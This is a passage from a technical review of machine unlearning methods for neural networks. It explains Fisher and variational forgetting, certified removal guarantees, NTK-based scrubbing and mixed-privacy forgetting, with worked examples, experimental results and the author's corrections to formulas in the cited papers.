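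Noise is more forgiving. Its average is zero, so an error in its size wastes some accuracy or protection without pushing the weights toward a wrong answer. They therefore set $h(w) = w$ and kept only the noise:

$$S(w) = w + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}F^{-1/4}\,n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

This procedure, called Fisher forgetting, adds noise to the original model without moving it toward the gold model. The noise has to hide the whole difference between the two, so the method works only if they are already close.

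The appendix to the 2019 paper reports that scaling the noise by $F^{-1/2}$ worked better in practice than the derived $F^{-1/4}$. For two directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.01, this makes the standard deviation 100 times larger in the flatter direction, instead of 10 times larger. The condition $\Sigma B\Sigma = \lambda\Sigma_h$ may explain why. If the original and gold models differ more in flat directions, with $\Sigma_h$ proportional to $B^{-1}$, then the best $\Sigma$ is also proportional to $B^{-1}$, and the standard deviation scales as $B^{-1/2}$.

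### Learning the noise

The Fisher matrix depends on gradients at a single point, which can mislead if the loss is very irregular nearby. Golatkar and colleagues' second method, variational forgetting, learns the noise by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\Sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)}\big[L_r(w+n)\big] - \lambda\log|\Sigma|$$

The first term penalizes noise that harms performance on the retain set, and the second rewards noise in every direction. The first term averages the loss over a neighborhood of $w$, so small irregularities in the loss matter less. In training, the method draws random noise, measures the loss, and adjusts the noise level of each weight.

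If the loss is quadratic, the solution is $\Sigma = 2\lambda B^{-1}$, so the noise scales as $B^{-1/2}$, the same exponent that worked better for Fisher forgetting.

### The 2019 experiments

The main tests used a small version of All-CNN, an image classifier built almost entirely from convolutional layers. Golatkar and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set they assembled from face photographs of ten celebrities. They first pretrained it on 100 other image classes or 100 other celebrities. The forget set was either 100 images from one class or the entire class. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

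They compared their methods with several simpler ones:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone.
- Negative gradient trains normally on the retain set but reverses the gradient for the forget set, so that the loss there rises.
- Random labels gives the forget set random labels and continues training on all the data.
- Hiding overwrites the part of the last layer that produces the forgotten class with random values.

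For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the errors (in percent) were:

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained (gold) | 19.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Negative gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 |
| Fisher | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 |
| Variational | 6.3 | 8.8 | 20.9 |

Fisher forgetting came closest to the retrained model on the forget set, but it also raised the test error by more than five percentage points and made the network misclassify 8% of the retain set. The variational result is harder to count as forgetting, because the network made slightly fewer errors on the forget set than on the retain set. This may be partly chance, since all the images in the forget set belong to one class and the noise can happen to favor that class.

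The ranking also changed with the network and the data. On a reduced ResNet-18, Fisher forgetting had 16.0% error on the forget set, below the gold model's 25.2%. On the faces with All-CNN, both methods had 8.0% error, compared with 15.3% for the gold model. The random-label baseline is just as unstable. It left all 100 CIFAR-10 images correctly classified here, but none in the later experiment by Sun and colleagues.

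Removing a whole class produced more uniform results. The Fisher, variational, negative gradient and hiding methods all reached 100% error on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, as the gold model did. Hiding changes only the last layer, so a method can reach 100% error without removing information about the class from the rest of the weights.

### Relearn time and the Streisand effect

To test more than the outputs, Golatkar and colleagues measured relearn time, the number of epochs (full passes through the data) a network needed to relearn the forget set when trained further on the full dataset. If the weights still contain most of what the network learned from the forget set, a few updates are enough to restore it. Networks treated with the simpler methods relearned a forgotten class quickly, even if they had misclassified every example in it. Networks treated with Fisher or variational forgetting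 took longer, and their relearn times were closer to the gold model's.

The target is the gold model's relearn time. A slower time is not always better, because a network that noise has damaged throughout could relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the forget set. Definitions of relearn time vary; in *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) count the epochs until the loss on the forget set is within 5% of the original model's. They reran Fisher forgetting on a dataset of 1,000 training images in five classes, removing half of one class. The scrubbed network relearned in 3.0 epochs, close to the retrained network's 3.3, but its test accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 94.8% for the retrained network.

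Golatkar and colleagues also compared the networks' confidence by computing the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when a network assigns all probability to one class and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. The original network was as confident on the forget set as on the rest of its training data, while the gold model was less confident on the forget set.

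Random labels caused the Streisand effect described earlier. Someone with a set of candidate images could pick out the forgotten ones because the network's entropy on them was unnaturally high, without needing to compare it with the original model. Fisher and variational forgetting brought the distribution of entropies closer to that of the gold model, so the forgotten images stood out less.

### Fisher noise in other fields

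Researchers have since used the method for problems that do not involve deletion requests. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (Falzari and Sabatelli, 2025) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. Such programs can overfit to their earliest experiences, a problem called primacy bias. Falzari and Sabatelli treat the current batch of experiences as the retain set and everything earlier as the forget set, and add Fisher noise after every ten updates. They leave out the Newton step because ordinary training already moves the weights in a similar way, and repeating a full step so often would disrupt learning.

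In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the average score rose from 95 to 150, compared with 120 for periodically resetting the network. With a four-legged robot, it rose from 650 to 850. The method brought little or no gain in several simpler tasks and failed to learn one of them, Acrobot. The noise can therefore help a network keep learning, but without a gold model to compare against, these scores are not evidence that it removes particular data.

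*Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) uses Fisher information to remove the effects of poisoned training data from a system that identifies which websites people visit over an anonymous network. The 2019 scrubbing method adds the least noise to weights with high Fisher values, but the paper incorrectly describes the noise as proportional to those values.

### What a bound of thousands of nats can assure

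Golatkar and colleagues also quantified the information left after scrubbing. They trained the original and gold models from the same seed, added noise to both, and calculated the KL divergence between the two resulting Gaussian distributions. The results ranged from about 3,000 nats for 100 faces to 458,000 for a whole CIFAR-10 class, compared with less than one nat in their logistic regression experiment.

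For 100 CIFAR-10 images with Fisher forgetting, the bound was 33,400 nats. The raw pixels of 100 such images amount to about 1.7 million nats, so the bound would rule out a complete uncompressed copy in the weights. But identifying which 100 of the class's 5,000 images were removed takes only about 490 nats, so an attacker who could extract 2% of what the bound allows might identify all 100. The smallest bound, for faces, is also more than enough to identify the forgotten photographs.

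This does not show that the networks leak that much, because the local bound can be very loose. The reported figures can also be too optimistic, since Golatkar and colleagues computed them from a single seed, while the inequality requires an average over all seeds. The figures are more useful for comparisons. For instance, at a fixed $\lambda$ the bound grew with the size of the forget set, and variational forgetting had a lower bound than Fisher forgetting on CIFAR-10. But for a deletion request, the owner would want a small bound proved in advance.

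### Noise with a formal guarantee

The usual guarantee, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, applies the tolerance borrowed from privacy research to the weights. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning algorithm. There must be a reference algorithm $\bar{\mathcal{A}}$, which never sees the forget set, such that for every forget set and every set $O$ of possible weights,

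$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), D, D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{\mathcal{A}}(D_r) \in O] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The reference algorithm plays the same part as the certificate $S_0$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an observer who sees either kind of model with equal probability can tell which it is at most 73% of the time.

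Gaussian noise satisfies this definition if its standard deviation is at least $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between the two models before noise. At these settings the standard deviation must be at least about $4.8\Delta$. The 2019 experiments fell far short of this. If a bound of 3,000 nats came entirely from the distance between the weights, that distance would be 77 times the standard deviation of the noise. The difficulty is proving that $\Delta$ is small, so that the noise can be small too.

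Data removal can be proved for convex models. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo and colleagues apply a Newton step to a linear classifier and bound the gradient that remains. They also show why even a small remainder must be hidden, using a model with a separate weight for each possible training example. Each weight is zero unless its example was in the training data, so shrinking a weight almost to zero still reveals that the example was there.

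The model's owner adds the randomness during training, before anyone asks for a deletion, by including a random linear term $b^T w$ in the loss. After a Newton step with leftover gradient $u$, the weights exactly minimize a loss in which $b$ has shifted by $u$. If $b$ varies much more widely than $u$, the original and shifted values are almost equally likely, so no one can reliably tell from the weights which one the owner drew. The leftover gradients add up over successive deletions, and the owner must retrain once they exceed a preset limit.

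Guo and colleagues tested this on one million photographs of scenes, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Allowing more than 10,000 removals before the next retraining reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A network trained on public images turned the photographs into features, and the guarantee covered only the linear classifier trained on those features.

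Later work on convex models tries to add less noise. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) sets the noise by how far a deletion could have moved the model given the actual retain set, rather than for the worst possible dataset. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the noise to the example being removed, but when training is noisy, its full guarantee covers only ridge regression, a form of least squares. But Shang and colleagues find that when only the noisy weights are kept after each deletion and the guarantee must cover all published models together, the noise grows with the square root of the number of deletions, so 100 deletions need about ten times as much noise as one.

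A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail to hold for the rounded numbers that a computer stores. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that rounding errors can build up over many deletions until a model solves its stored equations perfectly but is too far from the retrained one. They propose checking each finished model before release.

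### Certified noisy fine-tuning

For a deep network, nobody can compute a useful limit on how far a deletion moves the weights. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) instead impose a limit by rescaling any weight vector longer than $C_0$ to that length. Two rescaled models can then be no more than $2C_0$ apart, whatever the loss function. Earlier guarantees for non-convex losses required a smooth loss, and usually a known limit on how fast its gradient changes. That limit is impractical to find for modern networks.

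Adding all the noise at once would destroy the model. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight would have a standard deviation 9.7 times the length of the weight vector. Koloskova and colleagues instead spread the noise over $T$ steps of fine-tuning on the retain set. In each step, they clip the gradient to length $C_1$, move the weights with learning rate $\gamma$, and add noise.

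The proof imagines two runs, one starting from the original model and one from the retrained model. Clipping limits how far a step can push the two apart, and each dose of noise hides part of the distance between them. Without weight decay (a pull of all weights toward zero), the required noise per step is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2$$

The required noise is smallest at $T = C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. With $C_0 = 20$, $C_1 = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the optimum is 200 steps, each adding noise with a standard deviation of 29, compared with 194 when noise is added only once. Weight decay allows less noise because it shrinks the influence of the starting point at every step. The owner can then fine-tune normally to recover accuracy, since further training on the retain set cannot weaken the guarantee.

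Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with only 20,000 weights. Accuracy collapsed during the noisy steps, then recovered to 50% after 23 epochs, compared with 30 for retraining. They also tested a larger pretrained network, training and unlearning only its last few layers. On CIFAR-100, unlearning saved 2 epochs out of 34.

It is unclear how much of this speed-up comes from what the original model had learned. Adding all the noise at once also beat retraining, reaching 50% after 25 epochs, even though the noise vector was more than a thousand times longer than the weight vector. In one of the noisy fine-tuning runs, the reported settings halve the weights at each of 30 steps, which would leave less than a billionth of their original values. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to information that survived the noise, but a better starting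 point for training could have the same effect.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, explain why a guarantee this broad limits how much time unlearning can save over retraining. The guarantee holds for any two starting models, including one with random weights. If a fixed number of steps from the original model gives a good model 95% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 1$ the same steps must succeed at least 86% of the time from random weights. The procedure could therefore train a model from scratch, so it cannot be much faster than the fastest retraining.

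They also found that the damage could last. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning cut accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. To reduce the damage, they add noise to one block of weights at a time and replace the limit $C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. Removing one CIFAR-10 class this way took 0.85 minutes and gave 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 46 minutes and 86.1% for retraining.

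The estimate reintroduces Golatkar and colleagues' assumption that training is stable. Dolgova and Stich obtain it from ten pairs of training runs, with and without some of the data, so it is worthwhile only if the owner can reuse it for many similar requests. The guarantee also holds only if the estimate is right.

Guarantees can fail when their assumptions don't hold. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained and unlearned a network while randomly varying the forget set, then tried to guess from the resulting model which examples had been in it. Their success rate gives a lower bound on the true $\varepsilon$. For a Newton step plus noise, whose guarantee is proved only for convex losses, the bound on a CIFAR-100 network was 142.5, so high that the guarantee would be meaningless. For plain fine-tuning on the retain set, it was around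 80. The bound for certified noisy fine-tuning was close to zero, but it stayed there even when the claimed $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, so the audit may be too weak to detect what leaks through that much noise.

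## Scrubbing through a linearised network, with a bound on what outputs reveal

Fisher forgetting only adds noise to the original model's weights, so the noise has to hide their whole distance from the gold model. In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), Golatkar and colleagues returned to moving the weights before adding noise. They calculate the move from a linearised version of the network, whose training has an exact solution, so the noise only has to hide the error in that calculation. They also bound what an attacker can learn from a model's outputs, which is usually much less than the weights reveal.

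### Many weights with the same outputs

A model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, illustrates the problem. The retain set is one example, for which the model's output is $w_1$ and the target is 1. The forget set is also one example, for which the output is $w_1 + w_2$ and the target is 3. Training starts at $(0,0)$. Training on both examples ends at $(1,2)$, which fits both targets. Training on the retain example alone ends at $(1,0)$, because the output for that example does not depend on $w_2$. The ideal scrubbing shift is therefore $(0,-2)$.

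A Newton step cannot find this shift. At $(1,2)$ the model already fits the retain example, so the gradient of the retain loss is zero. The loss is also flat along $w_2$, so the Hessian has no inverse. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves more generally that if a model fits every training example exactly, all the loss gradients are zero, and any update built from them only adds whatever noise the method includes.

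A network's *null space* is the set of directions in which its weights can change without affecting its outputs. Removing some training data can shift the weights along these directions, and an attacker could exploit that shift only by reading the weights. The 2019 bound compares weights, so it overstates what an attacker who sees only outputs can learn.

### From the forget set to the outputs

Golatkar and colleagues describe the attacker's position as a chain:

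$$D_f \longrightarrow w \longrightarrow S(w) \longrightarrow f_{S(w)}(\mathbf{x})$$

The forget set influences the trained weights, the owner scrubs those weights, and the attacker submits a list of inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and sees the scrubbed network's outputs. These outputs are the final activations, which give the full list of class scores or probabilities for each input. An interface that returned only the predicted label would reveal less.

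Let $Y$ again be some fact about the forget set that the attacker wants to know. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that processing a quantity cannot add information about where it came from. It follows that

$$I(Y; f_{S(w)}(\mathbf{x})) \;\le\; I(D_f; f_{S(w)}(\mathbf{x})) \;\le\; I(D_f; S(w))$$

The attacker recovers at most the information about the forget set in the outputs (the black-box bound), which is at most the information in the scrubbed weights (the white-box bound). This inequality holds even if scrubbing uses the forget set, because the outputs still depend on the forget set only through the scrubbed weights.

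An owner could shrink the middle term by adding noise to the outputs or hiding a class. Golatkar and colleagues do not count this as forgetting, because the information would still be in the weights. Their method changes the weights, and they use the black-box bound to measure how much information the outputs still reveal.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a deep network, so Golatkar and colleagues bound it, as they did in 2019. They compare the scrubbed model with a retrained one given similar noise, and average the comparison over forget sets and random seeds. Some later methods instead estimate mutual information during fine-tuning and penalise it.

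### The two bounds for Gaussian noise

Suppose scrubbing shifts the weights to $h(w)$ and adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, while the certificate adds noise with covariance $\Sigma_0$ to the retrained weights $w'$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula, which gives the white-box bound:

$$I(D_f; S(w)) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta w^T \Sigma_0^{-1}\Delta w + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\Sigma_0^{-1}) - \ln|\Sigma\Sigma_0^{-1}| - p\Big]$$

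Here $\Delta w = h(w) - w'$ is the remaining gap and $p$ is the number of weights. If the noise is small, the outputs react almost linearly to it, so they are approximately Gaussian too. Let $J$ contain the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights at the scrubbed model, and $J'$ the same gradients at the retrained model. The covariances of the outputs are then $\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}} = J\Sigma J^T$ and $\Sigma'_{\mathbf{x}} = J'\Sigma_0 J'^T$, and the black-box bound is

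$$I(D_f; f_{S(w)}(\mathbf{x})) \lesssim \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Delta f^T \Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}'^{-1}\Delta f + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}'^{-1}) - \ln|\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}'^{-1}| - nc\Big]$$

where $\Delta f$ is the gap between the outputs, $n$ is the number of queries and $c$ is the number of classes.

The main text of the 2020 paper has a plus sign before the logarithms, while the supplement has the correct minus sign. The sign makes no difference if both models receive the same noise, since the logarithm is then zero. But if a single weight received half the variance that the certificate adds, the main-text formula would give $-1.19$ nats, which is impossible because information cannot be negative. The correct value is about 0.1. Both versions also leave out the factor of ½, which only makes the bound twice as large as necessary.

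The white-box bound compares vectors with one entry per weight, often millions, while the black-box bound compares vectors with one entry per class for each query. A few queries can therefore reveal little even when the weights are far apart. Like the 2019 bound, both require the retrained weights.

In the two-weight example, suppose the owner adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight of the original model, without shifting it. The gap from the gold model is $(0,2)$, so the white-box bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2^2 = 2$ nats. How much of this a single query can reveal depends on the query:

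| Gradient of the output | Gap in output | Noise in output (standard deviation) | Bound in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$, the retain example | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$, the forget example | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $(0,0.01)$ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

In the last row, the two models' outputs differ by only 0.02, yet the query reveals everything the weights would. The noise barely changes the output, so even this small gap is detectable. Golatkar and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft such queries, so similar outputs do not guarantee that little information leaks.

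In a deep network the gradients also depend on the weights. The worst queries are those where noise barely changes the retrained model's output but greatly changes the scrubbed model's output. If noise spread the scrubbed model's output ten times as widely as the retrained model's, one output could reveal up to 47 nats of information, even if the two models' average outputs were equal.

An attacker learns nothing more by repeating a query, because the owner draws the noise once and the same input always produces the same output. Querying different inputs can reveal more. In the example, the outputs for the retain and forget inputs together reveal both weights. Golatkar and colleagues leave open whether unlimited queries would always reveal a deep network's weights, which would make black-box access as informative as white-box access.

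### The neural tangent kernel

To calculate the shift, Golatkar and colleagues replace the network with a linearised one, its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights $w_0$:

$$f^{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\,(w - w_0)$$

The network remains a complicated function of its input, but its outputs are now linear in the weights. The *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, measures how similar two inputs' gradients are:

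$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla f_0(x)\,\nabla f_0(x')^T$$

The kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ determines how much a small training step on $x'$ changes the output for $x$. In the two-weight example, the retain gradient is $(1,0)$ and the forget gradient is $(1,1)$, so $\Theta_{rr} = 1$, $\Theta_{rf} = 1$ and $\Theta_{ff} = 2$.

Let $G$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the training outputs, and let $Y$ from here on be the list of training targets. With a squared loss and gradient flow, training converges to

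$$w_D = w_0 + G^T\Theta^{-1}(Y - f_0(D))$$

Every training update is a combination of the rows of $G$, so the weights end at the point closest to $w_0$ that fits all the targets. The starting point therefore determines where in the Hessian's null space training stops, which the Hessian alone does not. If there are more examples than weights, the Hessian is normally invertible and the same reasoning gives the Newton step again.

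Theory supports the linear approximation for extremely wide networks. Golatkar and colleagues rely on pretraining instead of great width, since fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. They found that the loss was smooth and almost convex around the pretrained weights, and that the paths of the original and retrained models stayed close together.

The approximation is still imperfect. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the outputs of trained networks of ordinary width generally differ from the kernel's predictions, and adds a learned correction to them. Another remedy is to train a linearised model from the start, so the formula applies to the model in use.

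### The one-shot shift

The retrained weights follow from the same formula, with the retain set in place of the full data. Subtracting one solution from the other gives the shift:

$$h(w) = w - P\,G_f^T M V$$

with

$$P = I - G_r^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}G_r, \qquad M = \big(\Theta_{ff} - \Theta_{rf}^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf}\big)^{-1}$$

$$V = Y_f - \big[f_0(D_f) + \Theta_{rf}^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}(Y_r - f_0(D_r))\big]$$

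The bracketed term in $V$ is what the linearised gold model would predict for the forget set, so $V$ is the part of the forget labels that the model could not have learned from the retain set. In the example, the gold model predicts 1 for the forget example and the target is 3, so $V = 3 - 1 = 2$.

The projection $P$ removes from the forget gradients any component in the span of the retain gradients. Here it turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$, and moving along $(0,1)$ does not change the output for the retain example. $M$ corrects for the length of the projected gradients, because a shorter gradient requires a larger move to change the output by the same amount. In this case $M = 1/(2-1) = 1$. The shift is $-(0,1)\times 1\times 2 = (0,-2)$, which correctly takes $(1,2)$ to $(1,0)$.

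The formula in the 2020 paper has two sign errors. It adds the shift, and inside $V$ it adds the prediction learned from the retain set, where both should be subtracted. In the example it gives $(0,4)$, which would move the model to $(1,6)$, further from gold than before. The mistake seems to begin in the supplement, where the formula for the trained weights has $f_0(D) - Y$ instead of $Y - f_0(D)$. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) derives the same shift with the correct signs. The code behind the 2020 experiments was probably right, since the scrubbed networks moved toward the retrained ones.

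### The trapezium correction and the noise

The formula assumes a squared loss, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Golatkar and colleagues adapted the formula by approximating cross-entropy, but it worked better when they left out the loss's curvature. They also changed weight decay to pull the weights toward their pretrained values instead of zero, which keeps the network where the linear approximation is good. The theory linearises around the pretrained weights, but linearising around the original model gave a better direction for the shift.

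The linearised network moved in the right direction during training but not far enough. Golatkar and colleagues suggest this is because it is hard to match the speed of gradient flow to that of real training, which takes finite steps. A shift calculated from the linearised network would then also be too short.

Their correction, described in the supplement, is the "isosceles trapezium trick". Two corners of the trapezium are the endpoints of linearised training with and without the forget set. The third corner is the original model, and the fourth is the unknown retrained model. The method assumes that the side joining the two real models is parallel to the side joining the two linearised ones, and that the other two sides have equal length. The length of the corrected shift is then

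$$\|w' - w\| = \|w'_{\mathrm{lin}} - w_{\mathrm{lin}}\| + 2\sin\alpha\,\|w_{\mathrm{lin}} - w\|$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle at which the equal sides lean outward. If the linearised endpoints are 2 units apart and the equal sides are 3 units long and lean out by 10 degrees, the corrected shift is about 3.04 units long. The direction stays the same. This is a geometric guess about where the retrained model lies, and nothing guarantees that the real models form such a shape.

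After the shift, the method adds Fisher noise with covariance $\lambda F^{-1}$, computed at the new weights, to cover the error that remains.

### The 2020 experiments

Golatkar and colleagues ran small tests, using 100 training images from each of five classes in CIFAR-10 and in their celebrity dataset, Lacuna-10. They removed 25 images from one class. They pretrained All-CNN and ResNet-18 on other classes, then fine-tuned both networks until they made no errors on the training images. They ran each experiment three times. They compared their method with Fisher forgetting, further fine-tuning on the retain set, and retraining. The supplement adds tests on TinyImageNet.

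On most measures, the scrubbed networks fell within the range of the retrained ones. Fisher forgetting needed so much noise to match the retrained networks' error on the forget set that its error rose on the retain and test sets. The new method needed less noise because its shift had covered much of the distance to the retrained model. It also had the best relearn times. Fine-tuning did poorly on every measure.

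For the membership inference test, Golatkar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish retain-set images from test images by the entropy of the network's predictions, then applied it to the forget set. It labelled the forgotten images as training data about as often for the scrubbed networks as for the retrained ones. With Fisher forgetting, it sometimes labelled them as training data less often than for the retrained networks, a sign of the Streisand effect.

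They also measured *activation distance*, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' class probabilities for an image, averaged over all the images. If one network gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, and the other gives it 80% and 20%, the distance for that image is 0.2. The maximum is 2. Two networks can have the same accuracy on the forget set and still have a large activation distance, because they may misclassify different images or differ in confidence.

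Golatkar and colleagues measured the distance from the retrained network at points along the straight line from the original model to the scrubbed one. On the forget set, the distance fell steadily and was lowest at the scrubbed model, while on the retain set it stayed low throughout. This is good evidence that scrubbing moves the model in the right direction, but weaker evidence that the scrubbed model is indistinguishable from a retrained one, since that depends on how far apart two retrained networks typically are.

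Increasing the noise reduced both bounds and raised the test error. At the same test error, the black-box bound for one query was orders of magnitude below the white-box bound. Querying with forgotten images revealed more than querying with retain or test images, as in the two-weight example.

With 25 forgotten images, each misclassified image adds four percentage points to the error on the forget set, and three runs give only a rough idea of how much retrained networks vary. A method could score within that range and still leave a detectable trace.

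When they reran Fisher forgetting in 2026, Hsu and colleagues also tested this method. They trained ResNet-18 without pretraining, which removes the condition the linear approximation relies on. The scrubbed network misclassified 7.0% of the forgotten images, against 8.3% for the retrained network, and its test accuracy was 95.4%, against 94.8%. These results are much closer to retraining than those of Fisher forgetting. The gap was larger under the membership attack, which failed on 16% of the forgotten images for the scrubbed network, 27% for the retrained network and 5% for the original. Relearning took 4.7 epochs, against 3.3 for the retrained network.

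Hsu and colleagues also added slight random noise to the forgotten images, and the scrubbed network recognised these altered copies more often than the retrained network did. They attribute this to the linearisation, which ignores higher-order effects of the weights. An attacker who searched for revealing queries instead of adding random noise could probably learn more.

### The size of the kernel matrix

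The method's main practical limit is computing and storing the projection. The kernel matrix has a row and a column for each pair of retain image and class, so memory grows as $c^2|D_r|^2$, and time grows as that quantity multiplied by the number of weights.

In the 2020 experiments, the matrix for 475 retained images and five classes had 5.6 million entries, which fits in a laptop's memory. Removing 100 images from CIFAR-10 would leave 49,900 images in ten classes, and the matrix would have about 250 billion entries and need about a terabyte at four bytes each. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not ready for production use, and suggested building up the projection gradually without storing all of it.

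Later work has reduced the computing demands, though usually by changing the method. In *Fast-NTK*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) apply the shift only to a small part of the network, such as the layers that rescale its internal signals. This part holds between 0.05% and 4.88% of the weights. They applied the method to networks with 88 million weights and datasets of 5,000 images, and put the earlier limit at about 8 million weights and 500 images. They compute the kernel exactly, so its size still grows with the square of the number of images.

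In one test, Li and colleagues removed a CIFAR-10 class from a deeper image classifier, ResNet-110, trained on 5,000 images. Accuracy on the retain set was 76.8%, compared with 79.0% after retraining, and accuracy on new images was 60.6%, compared with 65.6%. But training with random labels also reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and reached 61.2% on new images, so this test provides little evidence about the kernel's value. Li and colleagues also warn that their pretrained networks may already contain information about the forgotten classes, which makes it hard to erase everything using the forget set alone.

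Yang and colleagues avoid the full kernel by relabelling the forget set. They prove that, for linear models with more weights than examples, fine-tuning leads exactly to the retrained weights if each forget example is labelled with the gold model's prediction. They can calculate this prediction from the starting weights, the original weights and the projection. In the two-weight example, this changes the forget target from 3 to 1. Training from $(1,2)$ until both outputs equal 1 ends at $(1,0)$.

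For deep networks, Yang and colleagues treat the last layer as the linear model and estimate the projection from a sample of the retain set. This works because the last layer has only a few hundred inputs per image, so a large enough sample covers nearly all their directions. The proof no longer applies because the earlier layers change during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with millions of images.

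Block and colleagues also use a sample of the retain set. They alternate ordinary training on the retain set with steps that shrink the weights in directions orthogonal to the output gradients of the sampled examples. Starting from $(1,2)$, shrinking the weights without changing the output on the retain example leads to $(1,0)$, so in this case the method finds the gold model without using the forget example.

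However, the method's target is the smallest-norm weights that fit the retain set, which match the retrained weights only if training starts near zero. If the pretrained weights were $(0,5)$, retraining from them on the retain example would end at $(1,5)$, but the method's target would still be $(1,0)$. This counts as an error only if the gold model should start from the same pretrained weights.

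*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) also tests the projection on a larger dataset, ImageNet, using ResNet-18 but not the one-shot formula. Each update uses only the part of the forget gradient that is orthogonal to the gradients of individual retain examples. This protects the retain set in the same way as $P$, but it omits $M$ and $V$, which determine how far the weights must move to reach the gold model.

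## Mixed-privacy forgetting: separate weights for permanent and removable data

The kernel-based shift is inexact because it uses a linearised network to predict how an ordinary, non-linear one would have trained. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) avoided this mismatch in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* by training a linearised network from the start. They assumed that some of the training data would never have to be forgotten, and kept the linearised network accurate by first training an ordinary network on that data.

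### Core weights and user weights

Owners often start with a network trained on a large general dataset and adapt it with data from their own users. Golatkar and colleagues call the permanent data *core data* and the removable data *user data*. ImageNet could serve as core data, and so could a free collection of driving scenes. The owner trains a network on the core data in the ordinary way, which produces the *core weights* $w_c$. The owner then freezes them and adds a second set, the *user weights* $w_u$:

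$$f(x) = f_{w_c}(x) + \nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,w_u$$

This is the linearised network again, with $w_u$ as the change from the core weights. Training on the user data $D$ finds the $w_u$ that minimises a squared error plus an L2 penalty, which charges for large weights:

$$L_D(w_u) = \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\big\|f(x) - y\big\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|w_u\|^2$$

Here $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The outputs are linear in $w_u$ and the error is squared, so the loss is quadratic and one Newton step reaches the minimum of the retain loss. The gold model has the same core weights, with user weights retrained on the remaining user data. An owner who has already fine-tuned an ordinary network cannot apply the method to it.

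Because the core weights never depend on the user data, setting $w_u$ to zero removes the influence of all the user data at once and leaves the core network. That network is useful on its own only if the core data cover the users' task. If the core data are ImageNet and the users' classes are aircraft models, the core network might be of little use for telling those models apart.

### Why the L2 penalty matters

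In the two-weight example from the kernel method, the Newton step failed because the retain loss was flat along $w_2$. The penalty adds curvature in that direction.

With $\mu = 0.1$, training on both examples ends at $(1.10, 1.59)$ instead of $(1,2)$. The gradient of the retain loss at that point is $(0.207, 0.159)$, and the curvature is 1.1 along $w_1$ and 0.1 along $w_2$. Dividing the gradient by the curvature gives a step of $(0.19, 1.59)$, which moves the model to $(0.91, 0)$, the same point that retraining on the retain example reaches.

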